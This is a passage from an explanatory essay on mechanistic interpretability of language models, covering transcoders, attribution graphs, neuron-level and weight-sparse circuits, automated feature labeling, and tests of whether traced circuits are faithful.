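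The tanh function rises steeply at first, then levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. If the quantity in brackets is 1 for a single feature, the penalty is 0.76 (before multiplying by λ). If two features replace that one and the quantity is 0.5 for each, the total penalty is 0.92. This encourages training to find one feature that can take the place of several.

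### How accurate are the transcoders?

The table shows the figures Ameisen and colleagues reported in March 2025 for their largest transcoders. A perfect copy would have a reconstruction error of zero.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token, so a person might be able to look at the active ones. But the errors are large, especially for Haiku.

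Transcoder errors matter more when they accumulate over layers. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, a copy of the 18-layer model in which transcoder features stand in for all the MLPs, and compared its most likely next token with the original's. The two agreed on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts for which the original model had predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy tokens such as the second half of a common phrase, so I expect agreement to be higher on ordinary text. When researchers trace a particular prompt, they add back what the transcoders miss as unexplained error, which restores the original output.

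Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computing to train. With the same number of features, the version for the 18-layer model has 17 encoders and 153 decoders, a total of 170 matrices, compared with 34 in a per-layer version. Ameisen and colleagues still found that it performed at least as well as the per-layer version for the same amount of training computation, because it needed far fewer features to reach the same performance. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version would take about 3,800 hours.

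### Shorter paths may not be the real ones

On one example prompt, the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Much of the difference comes from repeated features. The per-layer transcoders showed a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoders replaced all of them with features in the first layer that write directly to the later layers.

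This is easier to read and makes tracing less likely to fail. If a per-layer transcoder fails to capture one Copenhagen feature in the middle of the chain, a researcher working backwards from the output may be unable to trace the chain past that point.

But the cross-layer version might not show how the network does it. In the original network, each MLP computes its output from whatever reaches it. If someone erased the Copenhagen signal halfway through, the later MLPs might stop reinforcing it. In the cross-layer transcoder, the early features would still write to those later layers. So the two could match exactly on the normal prompt but produce different outputs after an intervention.

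The per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept strengthening each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism. Per-layer transcoders are approximations too, so their longer path isn't necessarily the true one.

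### Features that are too specific

People would like each feature to match a concept at about the level of detail they have in mind, but transcoder features are often narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represented a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

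Researchers call this feature splitting, and it seems to get worse as transcoders get larger. Smaller transcoders tend to have more general features but capture less of what the model does. So researchers have to group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Feature splitting also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because they may involve different features from the same group.

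A related problem, feature absorption, produces general features that stay inactive in some of the cases they appear to cover. For instance, a transcoder might have separate features for New York and Los Angeles, and a third that is active for every US city except those two. Training favors this arrangement because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. A researcher who labelled the third feature "US cities" and found it inactive on a prompt about New York could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't treating New York as a city.

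Some features are also still polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues included one in their account of a prompt about Michael Jordan that was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They think better methods will need to represent concepts at several levels of generality at once, and other researchers have proposed SAEs designed to do this.

### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons may be better units than people assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons in two ways.

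One problem with earlier comparisons between SAE features and "neurons" was that they used the MLP's outputs instead of its neuron activations. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations, then mixes them into the 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect individual neurons to have distinct roles. That reason doesn't apply to the outputs, because each one is a blend of thousands of neurons.

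The other problem was how researchers picked the important units. Earlier work mostly used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds nonlinear functions fixed and is also used in ADAG. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

They compared the options on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher logit than "do". For each kind of unit, they kept the highest-ranked units, fixed the rest at their average values, and measured how much of the difference between the two logits remained. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With RelP, around 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference, which made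 the neuron circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

This is good evidence that researchers should try neurons first. Neurons need no extra training, and they leave no reconstruction error because they are part of the original network. The evidence also bears on Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoder features are more interpretable than neurons. They made that comparison after setting all weak activations to zero, and Arora and colleagues point out that they never built the same kind of graph from the complete set of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expect graphs of raw neurons to give plenty of insights.

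But a small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues' program selected 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even some of these 23 neurons don't fit their labels well. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

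Since they chose the 23 by hand and already knew what they were looking for, the match with Claude is less impressive than it sounds. The interventions are more convincing. Strengthening or suppressing the groups changed the model's top answer in five cases out of six, in ways that fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. They also adjusted a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, and on most of them the model then answered with the state instead of its capital.

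Edges are a bigger obstacle than neurons. For the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They later developed ADAG partly to deal with this. It describes each neuron by the input words that affect it and the output words it promotes, then groups neurons with similar descriptions. One language model writes a label for each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the label alone. On the capitals task, Arora and colleagues compared these labels with human ones for eight groups. Both kinds predicted the effects of the input words about equally well, with average correlations of 0.77 for the automatic labels and 0.78 for the human ones. The automatic labels were better at predicting the groups' effects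 on the output (0.81 against 0.65), although ADAG had the advantage of choosing the best of several candidate labels.

### Training a network with few connections

All of these methods start from a network that nobody designed to be readable. OpenAI tried training a more readable one by limiting each neuron to a few connections. In an ordinary network, a later neuron needs no extra connections to combine a concept spread over fifty earlier neurons, because it is already connected to all of them. When each neuron can keep only a few connections, the network does better if it stores the concept in one place.

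Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations, so that about a quarter could be nonzero at any point.

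To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks that each offer a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose between one closing bracket and two, depending on whether a list is inside another list. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. The set had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

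Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all their weights in use) that predicted code equally well. Some of this gap comes from the counting method. The program removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense model almost every remaining node keeps its connections to the others, so a dense circuit would have more edges even with the same number of nodes. Still, deleting the small circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance, so the models do depend on these circuits.

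The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. An early MLP has one neuron that is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which tells the two kinds apart, and this determines the closing mark.

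The parts involved have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so someone might have been able to find this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

The bracket circuit is messier, but it led to a more useful prediction. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. This should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten tokens. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the complete model wrongly closed them with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a mechanism read in one network had correctly predicted an error in others.

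However, the six channels (single numbers within the network) in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out other parts that have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

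### How much of a sparse network is readable?

Understanding a few circuits well could still leave most of a network unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. For example, one weight in a model trained on stories mattered mostly near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

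They then restored the weight only where the function applied. A description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on text the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
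| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, since the others also differ in their training text. By the stricter measure, the share of describable weights was about six times as large in the sparse one. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. That figure overstates how much is missing, because some of those weights barely affect the output. But even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed in the sparse models. A description that passes also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

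### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser without changing its size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

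Some of that inefficiency comes from training methods that could improve, but some comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with nonzero weights scattered across it doesn't break into such blocks. Gao and colleagues give the example of the H100, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way around the inefficiency.

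Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with a translator between them before every attention and MLP stage. Training encouraged the models to be interchangeable, so that one could run the first few layers and the other could run the rest. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines worked less well.

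These were only two examples, both in four-layer models, so bridges remain unproven. Gao and colleagues suggest using them to study narrow but important behaviours in large models, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything those models do.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second network. They approximate each matrix of weights in an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices:

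*W ≈ A × B*

This creates a new set of units between *A* and *B*. Each unit reads from a few inputs, adds them up with fixed weights and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can rank it or switch it off like any other node. The program uses a small sample of text to choose *A* and *B* so that they give accurate results on activations that occur in practice.

When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, their method matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1% of the data. It also usually needed fewer edges to preserve a model's behaviour on a task. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights. GPT-2 small was the only model in which they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, and they had to train the nonzero values further to stop errors from building up.

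The method takes little compute and works on much larger models than OpenAI's sparse transformers. However, the main comparisons count units and edges, and don't test whether a person can say what a unit represents. A unit that reads from only five neurons is still hard to interpret if each of those neurons responds to several unrelated things.

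## Building and reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token on one prompt, and by how much. The procedure below comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who build their graphs from cross-layer transcoder features.

### From a prompt to a graph

A researcher first has to choose a prompt and an output token to explain. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and built a graph that explains only the next token it produced, "DAG".

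They then build a *local replacement model* for the prompt by taking the ordinary replacement model and adding back, as a constant, whatever the transcoders miss. They also freeze the attention fractions and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps (the rescaling between layers) at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

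After freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. Between features, a signal passes only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that attention outputs and transcoders form an exactly linear graph for any given input. Attribution patching, in contrast, has to approximate the nonlinear steps.

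The graph's nodes are token embeddings, active features, errors and possible output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes, and inactive features don't appear. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.

The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)*

where *a_s* is the source's activation and *w(s→t)* is the effect that each unit of it has on the target's input. For two features,

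*w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of (W_dec,s^ℓ)ᵀ × J^ℓ × W_enc,t*

The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. W_dec,s^ℓ is what the source writes to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the direction the target reads. J^ℓ describes how a change in the stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position and layer. It adds up the effects along every route through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream.

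Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Each feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, so if the other edges into "say Austin" are 3 and −1, its total input is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. "Say Austin" is active as long as its threshold is below 4.

One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features rather than the number of pairs. At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have about 2,350 feature nodes and 2.8 million pairs of them. Roughly half of those pairs are possible edges, because the feature in the earlier layer must also be at the same position or an earlier one.

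### Adding up every path

A node's direct edge to the output can understate how much the node matters, because a feature may affect the output mainly through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each node by its total influence along all paths. They replace every edge with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming edges by their total so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

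An entry of A gives the influence along a single edge. The same entry of A² adds up all paths of two edges, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. A³ does this for three edges, and so on. The total is

*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

where I is the identity matrix. The formula works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The series also comes to an end, since edges only lead to later layers and no path can be longer than the network is deep. A computer can therefore add up every path in the graph by inverting one matrix, without listing any of them.

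A made-up graph for the Dallas prompt shows how this works.

| Target | Incoming edges | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas feature | "Dallas" 3, error 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| "Say a capital" feature | "capital" 2 | 1 |
| "Austin" output | Texas 5, "say a capital" 3, "Dallas" 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

"Dallas" has a direct influence of 0.2 on the output, which comes from A. Its path through the Texas feature adds 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which comes from A², for a total influence of 0.575. By the same method, "capital" gets 0.3 and the error node gets 0.125.

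Ameisen and colleagues use these numbers to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that traces back to input tokens rather than errors. In the example, it is 0.875. The *completeness score*, which is more lenient, averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error, giving more weight to influential nodes. In the example, it is 0.93. For one real prompt, which the research model completed with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80.

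Because the method uses absolute values, paths that cancel each other out still count in full. In the small network with inputs *a* and *b*, when *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and there is no ReLU, the paths through *h1* add up to zero and the output depends only on *h2*. Yet the method would give *h1* an influence of 65% and *h2* only 35%. Setting negative edges to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, would give *h1* all the influence. A node with a high score has strong paths running through it, but removing the node might not change the output.

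### How much pruning saves

Even short prompts can give graphs with millions of edges. To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then do the same for edges, with a threshold of 98%. They chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

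The table shows the results for another acronym prompt at four thresholds. The last column assumes that a person spends two minutes on each node, which is a guess for illustration.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 7.9 hours |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 4.6 hours |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1.8 hours |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.9 hours |

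Early cuts lower the score less than later ones. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers it by 0.04, while removing only 28, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12. A graph that takes less than an hour to read leaves out over 40% of what this score measures.

Published diagrams are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues don't score them, because they often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

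### Labels and groups

The features in a pruned graph are only numbered, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Early-layer features that are active on particular words and late-layer features that promote particular words are the easiest to label. Features in the layers between are often more abstract, and a person may have to look at the passages where they are active, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to.

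The person then groups features with similar roles into what Ameisen and colleagues call "supernodes". In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", differing in the contexts or capitalisation of the word they respond to. They form one group because only the initial D matters for this prompt and all three promote the same later features. The grouped graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these features promote "DAG".

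Grouping features depends on judgement. The same three features might belong in separate groups for a prompt about digital cameras. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no single method that produced all the groupings they needed.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of labelling because researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99, and plotted on a 100-by-100 grid where each feature was active. A feature that detects a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on final digits as a regular pattern of dots.

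For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several routes that run side by side:

- On the last-digit route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings. This activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
- On the approximate-size route, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to features for "the sum is about 92". Another route of medium precision also helps to estimate the size.

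The routes then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since any value between 90 and 100 would also lead to 95. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

The network needs the features for pairs of endings as an intermediate step, because a feature that takes the two numbers as separate inputs can't detect "the sum is 5" without also being active on some sums of 4 or 6. Before its activation function, such a feature adds up its inputs, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well.

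Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by setting each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a final digit suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features on the two inputs did the opposite.

The answers were harder to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. It looks as if the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the first result. Both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, which is good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the size of the sum separately. The experiments don't establish a rule for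 which wrong digit appears.

This account also covers more than one prompt. The direct weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, and among features active on addition problems, most of these connections make sense. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Interpreting the weights this way works much less well across all the model's features, because many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together.

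Even with addition, people mislabelled features when they relied on passages of text. They thought the feature for the pair "6 and 9" represented "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 often came next. They could find the mistake by checking the grid of 10,000 problems, but no such grid exists for a concept like "harmful request".

### What frozen attention hides

In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend. The graph can't show this because the attention fractions are frozen, so it records what the heads moved between positions but not why they moved it.

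An attribution graph sometimes leaves out the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which show only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had traced this kind of mechanism in a two-layer model four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could be seen as a step backwards in such cases.

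The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is the step that most needs explaining.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query position and the key position. If the stream at each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

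*score = sum over query features i and key features j of a_i × a_j × (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for constants and errors*

The *a*'s are activations, the *v*'s are the features' directions in the residual stream, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If 100 features are active at each position, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. A program ranks the pairs by size so that a person can start with the largest.

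A person also needs to know which heads to look at, and here the number of paths becomes a problem again. Two transcoder features ten layers apart can be linked through any sequence of heads in between. In a model with 12 heads per layer, that gives 13^10, or about 138 billion, possible routes at a single position. Kamath and colleagues get round this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The contribution of head *h* to an edge is then

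*a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)*

where O_h and V_h are the weights that determine what the head copies, and the last factor is the fraction of attention that goes from the target's position to the source's. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried training a replacement for the attention layers, but its errors built up from layer to layer.

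The new graphs show how the model processes "Aunt Sally". At the first "Sally", heads attend to the previous word because "first name" features on the query side match "title before a name" features on the key side. These heads add the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads combine two rules of thumb, one for finding any name and one for finding the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

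They had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features on the key side. They always do this to some extent, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. This confirmed the main part of what Ameisen and colleagues could previously only guess.

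However, the method explains attention scores, not the final attention fractions, which also depend on the scores at all the other positions. A head may attend to B partly because something lowered the scores of A and C. All the necessary numbers are available, but a person has to search through them by hand.

Later researchers looked for simpler units than individual pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space where queries and keys are compared into a few readable components. A head gives a high score when the query and key align in one of these components. Franco and colleagues used a related idea to trace their prompt-specific circuits.

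### The hours it takes

Almost anyone can now make an attribution graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for making these graphs and an interactive website run by Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), can analyse the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 on a free online processor. Transcoders are available for open models with up to 27 billion weights. By default, the library traces back from at most ten likely output tokens and keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes before pruning.

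Reading the graphs takes much longer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite Lindsey and colleagues for the figure that fully annotating one graph can take one to two researcher-hours. At two hours per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take

*10,000 × 2 = 20,000 hours*

or about ten years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. At one hour per token it would take five years.

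This is far less time than the arithmetic would take by hand, but the figure probably still understates the work. The estimate comes from short prompts, and by the end of a long answer, thousands of earlier positions could have contributed. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each useful graph required up to eight hours in total. Also, 10,000 separate explanations wouldn't explain how the answer's argument fits together.

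Nobody needs a graph for every token, because many tokens are obvious from the ones before them. If 100 tokens determined the answer's content, their graphs would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is realistic for an important decision but not for routine use, and someone would first have to find the right 100 tokens.

### Automatic labels and groups

Language models can do much of the labelling and grouping. ADAG (Arora et al., April 2026) groups neurons only if they match in both the inputs that affect them and the outputs they promote. It therefore separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

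Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on questions about state capitals without human help and tested the groups by switching them off. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both effects are roughly what a reader would expect from the labels.

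Patel and colleagues published a simpler pipeline in August 2026. GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, describes each feature using five passages in which it is active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that add nothing. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one.

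They ran it on 100 two-step prompts testing Gemma 2's knowledge of capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

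At these prices, annotating the graphs for a 10,000-token answer would cost between $500 and $6,000, although the prices are for short prompts in a small model. Someone would still have to read the graphs, which at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work.

Patel and colleagues also used automation to choose which graphs to read. Their pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and another model narrowed them to ten. People found two of the ten interesting. In one, the model under study continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had groups of features for rivers, although the sentence didn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

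The pipeline did badly on arithmetic. For around 200 addition problems, it produced 1,885 groups, and only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. About two thirds were named after things visible in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign. Someone reading these graphs would not have discovered the last-digit and approximate-size routes.

The groups nevertheless scored well on the usual automatic test, in which a language model reads a group's description and must pick the group's member from ten candidates. It chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a separate set of 15 graphs, the pipeline's groups of the 100 most influential features scored 83%, compared with 67% for groups that people had made. These scores show that the members of a group belong together, but a group can pass even if a reader can learn nothing from it about how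 the model under study reached its answer.

### Relying on a model's labels

A person who reads only the labels that a language model wrote may not be following the information at all. But requiring people to write every label themselves would be too strict. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers would need language models to describe even a completely reverse-engineered network in words. People also understand many things through labels they didn't write. For example, a climate scientist can reason with a variable called "sea surface temperature" without having read the code that computes it.

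The scientist can do this because the label supports correct predictions, and the same test applies here. A reader who sees the groups "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token" can roughly predict the effect of switching off either one, and the experiments match these predictions. That reader is following the information, even though a program did almost all the work. A reader whose graph of 36 + 59 contains only "digit tokens" and "plus sign" can't predict anything useful, even if those labels are accurate.

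Small error rates also add up. If each label is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, an account with ten groups has a 60% chance of having every label right.

Labels can be wrong without readers noticing. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice about leftover pills in 28% of its answers. They switched off a group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing", which should have made harmful answers less common if the label was right. Instead, the share rose to 56%. Another group was labelled "urgent medication reminders", but they concluded that it probably handles following instructions in general.

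These problems were discovered when someone changed the network and compared the result with what the label implied. Reading the graph more carefully would not have revealed them, because the labels made sense. A person who relies on automatic labels can run the same test on a random sample of groups, which takes far less time than labeling them all.

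## Checking whether a traced account is true

An account of a network can be right in several ways, and each has its own test:

- *Sufficiency*: the behaviour continues when researchers keep the circuit and switch off everything else.
- *Necessity*: the behaviour stops when they switch off the circuit.
- *Completeness*: nothing outside the circuit matters for the behaviour.
- *Specificity*: switching off the circuit damages this task more than it damages others.
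- *Predicted effects*: changing one part of the circuit has the effects on later parts and on the answer that the account implies.

A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a network answers "Austin" whenever *p* + *q* + 2*r* is at least 3. The units *p* and *q* are both 1 if the prompt mentions Dallas and both 0 if it doesn't. The unit *r* is always 1, and the network can't answer any question without it. The table shows four possible circuits for a prompt about Dallas.

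| Circuit | Total if only the circuit is on | Total if only the circuit is off | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* | 2 (no "Austin") | 2 (no "Austin") | Necessary but not sufficient |
| *p*, *q* | 2 (no "Austin") | 2 (no "Austin") | Necessary but not sufficient |
| *p*, *r* | 3 ("Austin") | 1 (no "Austin") | Leaves out *q* |
| *p*, *q*, *r* | 4 ("Austin") | 0 (no "Austin") | Not specific, because of *r* |

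The circuit with *p* and *r* passes the sufficiency and necessity tests. But it wrongly implies that removing *p* alone would stop the network from answering "Austin", when *q* would keep the total at 3. The complete circuit fails only the specificity test. It fails because the network uses *r* for everything, so the failure doesn't make the account wrong.

The results also depend on how researchers switch a unit off. The table shows results for units set to zero, but many researchers use a unit's average value instead. The average value of *r* is 1, so "removing" *r* that way would change nothing. Ameisen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and others, which found that common measures of faithfulness are very sensitive to such apparently minor choices.

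### Do interventions match the graph?

Besides suppressing hand-picked groups of features, Ameisen and colleagues made two broader checks of their attribution graphs. In one, they switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features' activations with the graphs' influence scores. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect each other most.

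The influence scores ignore signs, so Ameisen and colleagues compared them with the absolute size of each change. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the graphs correctly identify which features promote each other and which suppress each other.

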